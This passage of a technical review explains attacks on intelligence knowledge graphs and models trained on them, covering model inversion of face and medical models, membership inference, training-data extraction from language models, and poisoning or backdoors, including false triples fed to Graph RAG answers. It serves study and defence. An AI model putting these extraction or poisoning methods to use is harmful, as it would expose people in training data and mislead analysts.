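# Model inversion attacks and adversarial threats to intelligence knowledge graphs

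## Intelligence knowledge graphs and the two kinds of attack on them

A knowledge graph stores facts as nodes and typed edges. The nodes are entities, such as people, companies, ships and places, and the edges are the relations between them. Search engines, hospitals and banks all keep such graphs. They are particularly useful to intelligence, military and cyber-defence organisations, whose information arrives in pieces from intercepted calls, satellite images, informants, company registers and newspapers. A piece often means little until somebody connects it to the others. The graph records these connections, so analysts can search them and machine-learning models can learn from them.

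An intelligence knowledge graph, and any model that draws on it, can be attacked in two ways. An attack on confidentiality aims to learn what the organisation wants to keep secret. An attack on integrity aims to make the graph or the model wrong in a way that suits the attacker. The two require different access, and an attack on integrity can be easier to start, although it sounds harder. An adversary with no access to a classified network can still publish a false story, and the organisation may collect it unprompted.

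### A graph of four entities

One fact in a knowledge graph is a triple, written (head entity, relation, tail entity). An invented graph with four entities is enough to show most of what can go wrong. Anton Vey is a well-known businessman. Larkmoor Trading is a shell company, one with no real business of its own. The *Sable Tern* is a small cargo ship, and Port Osk lies in a country under an arms embargo. Three triples join them:

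- (Anton Vey, controls, Larkmoor Trading)
- (Larkmoor Trading, owns, *Sable Tern*)
- (*Sable Tern*, called at, Port Osk)

Anyone can look up the ship's owner in a shipping register and its past movements on a ship-tracking website. Only a few people know that Vey controls Larkmoor, and one of them informs for an intelligence agency. The triple linking Vey to Larkmoor turns an ordinary record about a freighter into a reason to suspect Vey of running weapons. That suspicion comes from following three edges together, so it no longer holds if any one of them is false.

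### From a report to an answer

Suppose a dock worker on the agency's payroll reports that the *Tern* unloaded at Osk at night, and that the captain takes orders from "A. Vey, the man behind Larkmoor". The agency collects the text and records who sent it and when. In the same hour it may collect thousands of other items, many from open sources that anyone can contribute to.

The next step is extraction, in which a program, now often a language model, marks mentions of entities in the text and the relations between them, and outputs candidate triples such as (A. Vey, controls, Larkmoor). This step already involves judgement, because "the man behind Larkmoor" could mean its owner, founder or lawyer, and the program has to choose one type of relation.

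The candidate triple still contains only a name, which the system must match to a person. Entity resolution decides which mentions in different sources refer to the same real person, place or thing. Here the system has to decide whether "A. Vey" is Anton Vey, the businessman, or someone else, such as Anna Vey, a customs clerk in Osk. It may compare spellings, birth dates, addresses and each candidate's existing links to other entities. If the system mistakenly merges the two people, all the clerk's edges become the businessman's, and if it mistakenly splits one person in two, the path from Vey to the port disappears.

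The system then stores the triple with its provenance, meaning where the fact came from and how it entered the graph. It may add a date, a confidence level and a classification marking. Sources often contradict each other, and a graph can store both versions or require a choice between them. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran its AIDA programme to keep rival interpretations side by side.

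To let a model learn from the graph, engineers turn it into numbers. A knowledge graph embedding is a learned list of numbers for each entity and relation, from which a model scores how plausible a triple is. In TransE, one of the simplest methods, the list for the head plus the list for the relation should land close to the list for the tail. The score is the distance by which they miss, with a minus sign in front:

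score(h, r, t) = −‖h + r − t‖

This example uses lists of two numbers, though real systems use far longer ones. If Vey is at (1, 2), the relation "controls" is (2, 0) and Larkmoor is at (3, 2), then Vey plus "controls" equals Larkmoor and the score is 0, the best possible. In Larkmoor's place, a freight company at (3, 3) scores −1, and Port Osk, at (8, 6), scores about −6.4. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time until stored triples score better than copies in which the program has swapped one entity for another.

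Link prediction uses such scores to propose facts missing from the graph. For the incomplete triple (Anton Vey, controls, ?), the freight company ranks second, although no report connects it with Vey. A careful analyst would treat that as a lead to check. Both kinds of attack are possible because the training triples influence the numbers. The secret triple partly determined Larkmoor's position, so an outsider who obtains the numbers, or even just the scores, has some evidence about that triple. A false triple in the training data would shift the numbers in the same way.

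At the end of the pipeline, an analyst can write a query that follows the graph's edges, for instance to list every port where ships of Vey's companies have called. In Graph RAG, the question is in ordinary language. A retrieval program picks out the relevant part of the graph, and a language model receives those triples as text and writes an answer from them. (Microsoft calls its own such system GraphRAG, without the space.) The language model needs no retraining when the graph changes, so a new triple, true or false, can affect answers as soon as the system stores it.

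### Maven and the Palantir Ontology

The US military's Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources and is used to choose targets. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how Maven shows surveillance and intelligence feeds on one map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets for people to check. An operator can then compare the aircraft or weapons within reach, order a strike and watch the result without changing systems. In 2024 the deployment at Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources. CSIS takes that figure from the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, and adds that industry sources say the number has risen significantly since.

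Use of Maven has spread quickly. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior Pentagon official who put the number of users at about 50,000 in January 2026 and above 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran had begun. A September 2025 contract extends access to all Marines (U.S. Marine Corps, *Marine Corps partners with Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office*, 2025), and NATO's own version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026 (NATO, 2026). In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered that Maven become a program of record, a formally approved program in the Pentagon's budget, by the end of September (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). The office in charge has since changed its name from the Chief Digital and AI Office to the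 Super Intelligence Office. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon declined in November to confirm who directs Maven.

CSIS does not call Maven a knowledge graph, but it quotes unpublished Palantir documentation that says Maven "is powered by the Palantir Platform". In *The Ontology system*, Palantir places a component called the Ontology at the center of its architecture. The Ontology turns separate data sources into objects, properties and links, which correspond closely to a knowledge graph's nodes, the facts attached to them and its edges. It also contains actions, which write changes back to other systems, and a layer of access controls.

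Palantir publishes a ready-made set of object types and relations for defence customers. The types include Intelligence Report, Tracked Entity, Organization, Facility and Target, as well as types for signals intelligence (SIGINT) and open-source intelligence (OSINT). A type can extend a more general one, so that a search for organisations also finds military units. Developers can also set rules for which type of object a link may reach, how many such links there may be and whether one must exist. In the example graph, such a rule would reject (Port Osk, controls, Anton Vey), because a port cannot control a person, but it would accept a false triple of the correct form.

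These documents do not name Maven. It is fair to infer that Maven stores at least some of its data as linked objects, but neither Palantir's pages nor CSIS's account shows which of the 179 sources are stored this way, or whether anyone trains embeddings on the linked data. Attacks on graph embeddings are therefore only a possible threat to Maven. Attacks through a language model are closer to its known design, because CSIS describes one Maven tool that lets users ask a model about documents they have uploaded, and another that provides assistants equipped with an organisation's own information. When CSIS wrote, Anthropic's Claude supplied the language-model functions, and the Pentagon was moving to other suppliers after a contract dispute.

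### Cyber-threat graphs

Cyber-defence teams build graphs of a different kind, largely from public data. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw an identifier, the US National Vulnerability Database adds severity scores and the affected products, and ATT&CK, a catalogue kept by the non-profit MITRE, describes the techniques that known hacking groups use. These data convert easily into triples such as (Log4Shell, affects, Log4j), which links a flaw to the logging software that contained it. With enough triples, an analyst can work from a few traces on a network to the group that probably left them. The ROAR study attacked automated reasoning over a graph of this kind.

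The sensitive part of the graph is usually the information a defender adds to the public part: which software each of its machines runs, what its sensors have detected and which intrusions it has noticed. Even an ordinary triple such as (payroll server, runs, Log4j) can show an intruder which machine to attack when combined with the public triple about Log4Shell.

### Why a relation can be secret when both entities are public

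As the payroll server illustrates, a list of a graph's entities may reveal almost nothing, because most of the information lies in which pairs have an edge between them. For example, 10,000 prominent business people and 10,000 registered companies allow 100 million possible triples of the form (person, controls, company), nearly all of them false. An adversary with both complete lists still has to find the few true triples.

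Palantir gives an example from military supply, though for another purpose. It traces a pair of night-vision goggles through the graph, up to the category of optical equipment and across to a unit that needs 20 pairs. The goggles are described in catalogues anyone can read, and the unit may well have its own website, but knowing that the unit is 20 pairs short would help an enemy plan a night attack.

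Vey already knows that he controls Larkmoor, so the triple would be no news to him. But he does not know that the agency has it, and learning this would hurt the agency in several ways. He could move the ship to another company before anybody acts. If only three people know of the arrangement, he could also work out who talked. If he learned instead that no triple connects him with the freight company, he could go on using it. In intelligence work, the presence of a record can be the whole secret, whereas much privacy research treats it as less important to protect than the record's content.

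### Who attacks, and with what access

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) set out the standard terms and classify attackers first by goal. They keep the term "integrity" but use "privacy" for what the intelligence world calls confidentiality, and they apply it to secrets about the model as well as secrets in its training data. They add availability, where the attacker wants to make the system slow or useless, and, for generative models, getting round restrictions on misuse. Intelligence graphs also face these last two threats, but neither involves leaking secrets or inserting false information.

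Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. An attacker with white-box access sees the model's internal parameters, and NIST's definition of a full white-box attack also includes knowledge of the training data and the design. Black-box access reveals only the model's answers. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as knowing the design but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interface that ordinary users have, and see white-box attacks mainly as a way to test against the worst case. For a military system, the worst case is not so remote. Harper quotes the same Pentagon official as wanting computing power in containers close to the front line, and an enemy who captured a container with a model inside might gain white-box access to the model.

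An attacker can also use outside knowledge. Anybody could assemble the public two-thirds of the example graph from registers and news reports. An attacker can then test attacks on this partial copy, called a surrogate graph, before trying them on the original. Vassilev and colleagues note that attackers extract more from language models when they know more at the start.

The simplest way to get black-box access is through an account, which an insider already has and an outsider can steal. Maven has over 100,000 users, so there are many potential insiders and many accounts to steal. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems, so each account may now give access to more than it once did. Palantir describes access controls that can restrict single rows and columns, and AI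 agents that take their permissions from the person or project they serve. If these controls work, someone who steals a supply clerk's password can see only what the clerk is allowed to see.

A model can weaken that protection. Its parameters mix together what it learned from every row in its training data, including rows that a given user may not open, and the access settings on those rows don't control what the user can extract from the finished model. Vassilev and colleagues point out that even if encryption keeps the training data confidential throughout training, someone may still extract part of it just by querying the finished model. Experiments are needed to measure how much can be extracted in practice. This matters to defence departments because they plan to train models on secret data. Harper's official complained that the Pentagon cannot train a model on a classified data set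 in commercial data centres, and asked Congress for money to build the Pentagon's own.

Attacks on integrity depend on who can write to the graph or its sources. Few outsiders can edit the graph directly, but many can write to the sources that feed it. Vey could file false papers with the company register, and the captain of the *Sable Tern* could broadcast a false position. An adversary might plant a report with an allied service, which then passes it on in good faith. Vassilev and colleagues describe how an attacker can tamper with web data by buying a lapsed domain that a published data set still lists and replacing the site's contents. They also recount an incident at VirusTotal, a service that shares malware samples, where somebody submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family to make the service misclassify it.

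Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over the training process. This argument is weaker for intelligence graphs. A company training an image classifier can choose its data from people with no motive to deceive it, but an intelligence agency has to collect data from the people it is watching, some of whom know they are being watched.

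### The attacks in NIST's taxonomy

NIST's scheme separates several attacks that are easy to confuse. On the example graph they come apart as follows.

- Model inversion uses a trained model to reconstruct features of its training data, with no particular record as a starting point: Vey's rival might recover a rough profile of the companies that the graph links to Vey.
- Membership inference starts from a particular record or triple and decides whether it was in the training data, so the result is a yes or a no and not a reconstruction.
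- Training-data extraction gets a generative model to output passages that it memorised in training, such as the dock worker's own sentence, where inversion might recover only the gist.
- Model extraction takes the model itself, its design or its parameters, and leaves the data alone.
- Poisoning puts something in where the others take something out: the attacker adds or alters data so that the model or graph errs as the attacker wishes.

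Vassilev and colleagues classify model inversion as a form of data reconstruction. They note that the original form of the attack, against classifiers, produces representatives of a class that resemble the training examples but are not copies of them. Embedding inversion is a closely related attack that reconstructs a text or other input from the list of numbers that represents it. The attacker starts with the numbers for one input rather than a model of the whole collection.

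Poisoning fits the scheme less neatly. NIST defines it as an attack that happens while a model is being trained. Some poisoning is meant to degrade a model generally. Targeted poisoning changes its output on a few chosen cases, and a backdoor makes it misbehave only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. All of these apply to a graph embedding. With Graph RAG, though, a false triple can affect an answer without any training, because the language model reads the triple when somebody asks a question. NIST has a separate term, resource control, for an attacker's power over material that a model takes in when it answers a query. Poisoning here covers both routes, since the attacker plants the same falsehood either way and may not know or care which route will bring it to the analyst.

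The two kinds of attack also interact in practice. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks by direction, such as data to model or model to data, and collects cases in which one attack helps another. Poisoning can make a model much more vulnerable to membership inference, and an attacker who has extracted a copy of a model can practise inversion on it. On a graph, that would mean somebody who plants false triples around Larkmoor might find it easier to learn whether the true one is there. One attack can also hinder another, as in a study Wang and Luan cite where a backdoor made a later attempt at model extraction less effective.

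## Recovering training data from a model's predictions

Researchers first demonstrated model inversion on a medical model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes account for part of the difference, so a medical consortium collected patient records from 21 sites in nine countries and fitted a linear regression, which predicts a patient's dose as a weighted sum of age, height, genes and other attributes. Researchers often publish such models while keeping the patients' records private. In *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014) tested whether an attacker who knew a patient's dose could use the model to infer the patient's genes.

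Their attacker can run the model on any input. The attacker also knows a few facts about the patient, such as age and height, and has some general statistics: how common each value of each attribute is, and how large the model's errors tend to be. The model normally goes from genes to dose. To go the other way, the attacker enters each possible genotype in turn, runs the model and compares the predicted dose with the real one. A genotype gains weight if the prediction is close, and common genotypes start with more weight than rare ones. This is an application of Bayes' rule:

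P(genotype | dose) = P(dose | genotype) × P(genotype) / P(dose)

The gene VKORC1, for example, comes in three combinations, G/G, A/G and A/A. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60% of people have G/G, 30% have A/G and 10% have A/A, and that the patient takes a low dose. Given G/G, the model predicts a much higher dose than the patient takes, and the probability of an error that large is only 0.05. The probability of the model's error is 0.20 for A/G and 0.50 for A/A.

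| Genotype | Prior | Probability of the dose | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.21 |
| A/G | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.43 |
| A/A | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

The products add up to 0.14, and dividing each by that sum gives the posteriors. A/A fits the dose best but is so rare that A/G has the highest posterior. The attacker therefore guesses A/G, and will be wrong more often than right. Still, knowing the dose lowers the probability of G/G, the obvious guess beforehand, from 0.60 to 0.21. If other attributes are unknown too, the attacker tries every combination of them and adds up the weights for each genotype.

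On the real data, the attack guessed the genotype correctly up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for an attacker without the model. Fredrikson and colleagues also trained a regression on the private records solely to predict the genotype, and it did only about five percentage points better than the attack.

### Learning about a person or about a population

Arguably, this is not a leak. The genes affect how anyone's body handles warfarin, so a good model of the drug would allow the same guess about a patient who was not in the study. In that case the guess relies on a general fact of pharmacology, and removing one patient's record before training would not have protected that patient.

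One can test the objection by running the attack on people inside and outside the training data. Fredrikson and colleagues did this with 2,644 patients in the training set and 853 outside it, and the attack was about 4% more accurate for those inside. The objection therefore holds for most of the warfarin result. The model did leak some information specific to the patients in its training set, but much less than the 22-point gain suggests.

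The same comparison gave a different result for decision trees, which sort people into branches by asking one question after another. *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, 2015) describes attacks on trees trained on lifestyle surveys and hosted by BigML, a company whose customers can publish their models. The goal was to infer whether a respondent had admitted to infidelity or to watching pornography. The warfarin method would wrongly conclude almost 60% of the time that somebody had watched a pornographic video in the past year. But for trees that users could download, BigML also disclosed how many training respondents had ended up on each branch. An attack that used these counts produced no false positives for people in the training data and was significantly less precise for everybody else, probably because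 a branch with only a few respondents is close to a record of those people.

Membership inference also relies on this kind of difference between people who are in the training data and people who are not. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2016) trained a separate model to detect the difference from a target model's predictions.

The objection is less reassuring for an intelligence agency than for a hospital, because a pattern that holds for a whole population may itself be secret. Suppose a model reveals that the agency treats a ship's change of owner followed by a night call at Port Osk as a sign of smuggling. Any smuggler can then avoid that pattern, including those whose ships never appeared in the training data.

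### From a name to a face

Trying every possible value is feasible with three genotypes and hopeless with a photograph. The images in the 2015 face experiments had roughly 10,000 pixels, each of which could take any shade of grey. But a face recogniser usually returns a confidence score with each name, and an attacker can use that score to steer a search. The aim is to find the image to which the recogniser gives the highest confidence for a chosen name:

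x* = arg max over x of f_y(x)

Here x is an image, y is the name, and f_y(x) is the recogniser's confidence that x shows y. The attacker starts with an image and computes the gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it slightly lighter would raise or lower the confidence. The attacker then changes every pixel a little in the direction that raises the confidence, and repeats. The 2015 attack also removed noise and sharpened the image along the way.

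The attack on the simplest recogniser, little more than a weighted sum of pixels for each person, produced a blurred but recognisable face. Fredrikson and colleagues showed the reconstructions to workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, who picked the right person out of a line-up more than 80% of the time on average. The most skilled workers succeeded nearly 95% of the time. Workers identified reconstructions from two networks with more layers less often, though still far more often than by guessing. The fastest reconstruction took 1.4 seconds, while those from the more complex models took 10 to 20 minutes.

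The population objection is weak here. General facts about people don't link a name to a face, except through hints such as sex, so anything else the search recovers about a named person must come from photographs of that person.

### Adding a generative model

On deep networks, the same search tends to produce an image resembling television static, which the network nevertheless classifies as the target person with high confidence. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes such images as adversarial samples, which score highly but have no meaning to a human. Training gives a network sensible outputs for photographs but hardly constrains its outputs for the far more numerous meaningless images, and nothing keeps a search through raw pixels among the photographs. *Privacy Leakage on DNNs* (Fang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) likewise finds that early attacks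 are much less effective on deeper networks trained on colour images.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses*, consider deep networks particularly vulnerable because complex models are more likely to memorise details of their training data. The difficulty for an attacker is finding those details among so many meaningless images.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *The Secret Revealer*, dealt with this by restricting the search to realistic faces. Their attack, known as GMI, uses a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. A generator turns a list of random numbers, called a latent vector, into a picture, while a discriminator learns to tell these pictures from real ones. The attacker trains the pair on public photographs of other people. After training, almost any latent vector gives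 something like a face, and the attacker searches for a vector z instead of searching for pixels:

z* = arg min over z of [ −log f_y(G(z)) + λ × L_prior(z) ]

G(z) is the picture the generator makes from z. The first term, the identity loss, is small when the target model assigns the picture to the right person. The second, the prior loss, is small when the picture looks realistic to the discriminator, and λ sets how much realism counts. Take a distorted picture with a confidence of 0.99 and a prior loss of 3, and a natural-looking one with a confidence of 0.80 and a prior loss of 0.5. With λ set to 1, their totals are 3.01 and 0.72, so the search prefers the natural face although the recogniser is less sure of it. (Again, these numbers are invented.)

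Later attacks improve the generator or the search. KEDMI, from *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2021), trains the GAN using the target model's predictions on public images, so the generator learns which features that model uses. PPA starts from a pretrained, high-resolution generator and selects images that still score well after random cropping and other changes. AlignMI (2025) averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the current image, which keeps the search closer to realistic images.

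DiffMI (2026) uses a diffusion model, the type of generator behind many image-making tools, and does not need to be trained for each target. Zhou and colleagues describe it as working on face recognisers that compare embeddings instead of choosing from a fixed set of names, so it is a form of embedding inversion.

### With gradients, scores or labels only

The gradient-based attacks so far need white-box access to the target model or some way to estimate the gradient. An attacker who has the model's parameters can also use the network's internal signals. LOMMA, for instance, maximises the raw score the last layer gives to the target person, before the model converts it into a probability.

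An attacker who sees only confidence scores can still rank candidate pictures. MIRROR keeps a population of latent vectors and uses a genetic algorithm to produce new ones from those that score best. This takes many queries. SMILE (2025) needs fewer because it first trains a surrogate model to imitate the target, then uses it to choose promising starting points. Zhou and colleagues note that all such attacks become less effective if the owner truncates the scores, adds noise to them or limits the number of queries.

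Withholding the scores altogether does not stop inversion. BREP-MI needs only the name that the model returns. It starts with a latent vector whose picture the model already labels with the target's name, and tests points on a sphere around it. If all the points get the target's name, it enlarges the sphere. If some get another name, it moves away from those and tests again. This moves the search toward the middle of the region that the model assigns to the target, where faces are assumed to be most typical of that person. LOKT instead collects the model's labels for many generated pictures, trains surrogate models on them, and carries out a white-box attack on the surrogates. Training the surrogates takes extra work, but an attacker can use them against every person the original model can identify.

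Another group of attacks skips the search. The attacker sends public images to the target model, collects the full list of confidence scores for each, and trains a decoder, a network that turns such a list back into the image. Given the list for a private image, the decoder reconstructs that image in one step. The attacker must first obtain the private image's scores, perhaps from an intercepted message or a log. Fang and colleagues report that decoders have worked mostly on relatively shallow networks and greyscale images.

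Computing power is a modest obstacle to these attacks, and one a state could overcome. In *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem*, Kim, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) timed three generative attacks on a single consumer graphics card. GMI took between 7 and 17 minutes, depending on the target model and the images. PPDG-MI, which keeps retraining its generator on its own best reconstructions, took up to 49 hours for a batch of celebrity faces.

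### Explanations as an extra source

Some systems return an explanation with each prediction so that users can check the result. A saliency map highlights the parts of an image that influenced the prediction. Shapley values divide the prediction among the features of the input, so an analyst might see that a ship's route contributed more to an alert than its owner did. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, review four studies that used explanations in inversion attacks. They point out that several explanation attacks reconstruct an input that someone submitted to the model rather than a training record, so even a model that had memorised no training data could leak the inputs it receives.

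Inputs are easiest to recover from a linear model with independent features, where a feature's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the weight is 2, the average is 50 and the Shapley value is 30, the input was 50 + 30/2 = 65. Toma and Kikuchi, whose work Oksuz and colleagues cover, recovered inputs to linear regressions exactly. For more complex models, Luo and colleagues sent their own inputs to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM, learned how features related to Shapley values, and estimated another user's input from that user's Shapley values.

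Saliency maps help an attacker because they preserve the layout of the original picture. Zhao and colleagues found that a decoder reconstructed images better from a prediction and its saliency map than from the prediction alone. Withholding the maps did not fully prevent this, since the attacker could train a surrogate model to produce similar ones and still improve the reconstruction. An agency that stores explanations such as saliency maps with its alerts would need to protect them as carefully as the photographs and files its analysts submitted.

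In another of the four studies, Duddu and Boutet inferred a sensitive attribute from model explanations even after removing that attribute from the model's inputs, because other features correlated with it. The population objection applies here much as it does in the warfarin case.

### A typical member or an actual record

If a recogniser has a separate class for each person, a picture of a typical member of a class is a picture of that person. This depends entirely on how the developers chose the classes. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, puts sevens written by many people into one class, and a convincing seven need not match any of those sevens.

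Kim and colleagues used MNIST to test whether GMI, KEDMI and PPDG-MI recover actual training images or only recognisable digits. They made the task easy by assuming that the attacker's public data was identical to the private training data, and by comparing 50 candidates with each real image and keeping the closest. The target models assigned 73–95% of the reconstructions to the intended digit, but the reconstructions' structural similarity to the real images was only about 0.49 to 0.56, where identical images score 1. The attacks produced recognisable digits without recovering the ones that people had written. Kim and colleagues attribute this to classifiers keeping what separates one class from another and discarding much of what separates members of the same class. Language models, by contrast, can reproduce memorised passages word for word.

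Even when a class contains images of only one person, a reconstruction is usually not a copy of any one photograph. It therefore may not reproduce the background of a surveillance picture, which might show where the camera was. If the attack uses a generator, the generator will supply plausible skin, hair and lighting whether or not the target model retained any information about them, so a sharp picture is poor evidence of a large leak.

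### How researchers score success

Researchers usually want to score thousands of reconstructions, so they use a second classifier, trained on the same private images as the target model. They count a reconstruction as a success if the second classifier also assigns it to the intended person. This check should catch images that only match a quirk of the target model, but Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found that it often misses them.

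The same problem produced static in the early attacks on deep networks. A search for high confidence can end at an adversarial example, an image that the model classifies as the target although a person would not. Such images often transfer, meaning that another model trained on similar data for the same task also classifies them as the target. To measure this, Ho and colleagues compared reconstructions that did not show the target person with ordinary photographs of strangers, to which they had assigned identities at random. In one experiment with FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, the second classifier assigned 89.04% of the failed reconstructions to the target, but only 0.94% of the strangers' photographs to their randomly assigned identities.

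They then rescored 27 attack set-ups with Gemini 2.0, a general-purpose Google model that handles text and images. They gave Gemini each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. The table gives some of the results.

| Attack | Private images | Public images | Success by classifier | Success by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
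| PPA | FaceScrub | FFHQ portraits | 91.39% | 28.37% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | FFHQ portraits | 95.85% | 34.46% |
| IF-GMI | FaceScrub | MetFaces artworks | 72.50% | 1.56% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA celebrities | CelebA | 98.73% | 73.73% |
| PLG-MI | CelebA celebrities | FFHQ portraits | 88.67% | 48.47% |
| LOMMA | CelebA celebrities | CelebA | 90.13% | 79.93% |
| PPA | Stanford Dogs | AFHQ animals | 81.98% | 74.58% |

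No attack reached an 80% success rate when measured by Gemini. In the worst case, the classifier accepted 99% of the reconstructions that Gemini rejected. The two methods can also rank target models' safety differently. PPA's success rate was almost 12 points lower against the MaxViT network than against ResNet18 when measured by the classifier, but nearly 2 points higher when measured by Gemini. A developer who relied on the classifier might therefore choose the less safe network.

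Gemini also makes mistakes. It correctly matched 93.84% of pairs of real photographs showing the same person and wrongly matched 4.41% of pairs showing different people. The 1.56% in the third row is below that false-match rate, so it may not represent any real success. But errors of this size can't explain a fall from 91% to 28%, and Ho and colleagues report that Gemini's answers agreed well with those of human evaluators, so the lower figures are the better guide. Even so, an attacker who recovers 28% of the people in a secret database has done a lot of damage.

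The rows with different public images show that the attacker's generator matters a lot. PLG-MI did far better when its public images came from the same collection as the private ones, and IF-GMI had almost no success with faces from paintings and sculptures. For dog breeds, where any dog of the right breed counts as a success, the two scoring methods give nearly the same results.

Other measures include the distance from a reconstruction to the nearest private images and how realistic the reconstructions look as a group. For the Knowledge Extraction Score, researchers train a new classifier on the reconstructions and test how well it classifies real data. An attack could score well on this measure by capturing what distinguishes the classes, without producing a picture that anyone would recognise.

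### Recognisers trained on classified images

Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline*, built a test of this risk for military models that might be captured. The US Military Academy sponsored the work. Besides the usual classifier score, the test includes two measures based on vision-language models, which connect pictures with words. One measures whether a description of the reconstruction indicates the correct class, and the other measures whether a model can match the picture to the correct label. With pictures of everyday objects, the vision-language model found the correct label for 90% of the reconstructions from one network, VGG16, and about 70% from another, ResNet50.

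The team then attacked a classifier for five types of military vehicle, including tanks, air-defence systems and self-propelled artillery. The classifier score was 100%, but this means little because the attack saved only pictures that the target model classified correctly. The success rate was 14.64% by description and 25.84% by label, compared with 20% for guessing among the five labels.

These low figures are weak evidence that the model is safe, because the vision-language models could hardly recognise the real vehicles. The one that wrote descriptions correctly identified 36.3% of the test photographs, and the one that chose labels identified 11%. Shumaker and colleagues then tuned both models and the attack's generator on the private training images, and the attack's two scores rose to 27.66% and 33.18%. No real attacker would start with those images, so this was meant as a worst case.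 Even so, the better of the two tuned models correctly identified only 70.2% of the real photographs, and an enemy's vehicle specialist might see more in the reconstructions than either model did.

Faces are the more serious case. The agency watching the *Sable Tern* might train a recogniser on photographs taken at the quay, with a numbered class for each person of interest. The numbers alone don't identify anyone, but an enemy that captured the recogniser could reconstruct a face for each number and compare the faces with public photographs. Any match, perhaps to Vey or the captain, would suggest that the agency was watching that person. The reconstruction would only have to be good enough to pick one man out of the few dozen who work at the port. That task is closer to the line-up in the 2015 study than to Gemini's test, and easier.

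The risk from inverting an object recogniser depends heavily on how narrow its classes are. The appearance of a typical tank is no secret, but a class for one particular prototype could reveal that somebody has photographed it. The enemy most interested in that class is probably the one that built the prototype, and it can take its own photographs to train a generator. The poorer results with mismatched public images may therefore offer little reassurance, even though few public photographs of secret equipment exist.

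## Recovering text from language models and embeddings

A language model can leak more than a classifier because it sometimes repeats passages of its training data word for word. An intelligence service's exposure depends on how it connects the model to its reports. If it fine-tunes the model, which means continuing its training on the reports, training-data extraction may recover some of them from the parameters. If it converts the reports into vectors, lists of numbers that a search program compares with the numbers for a question, embedding inversion may recover text from the stored vectors. The service can also paste relevant reports into the prompt, the text the model receives, whenever an analyst asks a question. Without fine-tuning, the parameters then contain nothing from the reports, and an attacker has to get at the prompts, the answers or the stored reports. Many services would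 use a vector index to choose which reports to paste, which would expose them to embedding inversion too.

### Why a language model memorises

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, it receives the start of a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training reduces the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6.

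In the dock worker's report that the captain "takes orders from A. Vey", a model that has learned English can easily predict "from", but knowing English doesn't help it predict "Vey". To reduce the loss on that token, the model has to store something about this sentence or about others that connect the captain with Vey. Each further copy of the sentence pushes the parameters in the same direction, so repeated passages are more likely to be memorised. The model also has little way to predict a rare name or an arbitrary number except by memorising it.

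*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) showed that an attacker can recover passages of a model's training data even when the model's average loss is almost as low on new text. Many researchers had assumed that such models were safe. The team attacked OpenAI's GPT-2, whose loss was only about 10% lower on its training data than on other text. They generated a large amount of text with the model and selected samples to which it assigned abnormally high probability, mostly by comparison with a second model. Over 600 of the 1,800 candidates were verbatim training text, which OpenAI helped to confirm. They included one person's name, address, telephone number and fax number, and long random identifiers. Some of these strings came from a single document, though a document could contain the same string several times.

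As Wang and Luan note, this approach reduces extraction to membership inference, since the attacker only has to decide which of the model's outputs came from its training data. Carlini and colleagues were not looking for any particular secret, but a hostile intelligence service usually would be, and it might find nothing about the person it was targeting.

### Exact matches and probabilities

The usual test takes 100 tokens of known training text, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50, or about 37 words. The model picks the most probable token at every step, which is called greedy decoding, so the result is a plain yes or no. Chatbots normally choose at random among the likelier tokens, and one prompt can produce many different answers. Researchers therefore also calculate the probability that the model will emit the passage, by multiplying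 the probabilities of its tokens:

p(passage | opening) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(token 50)

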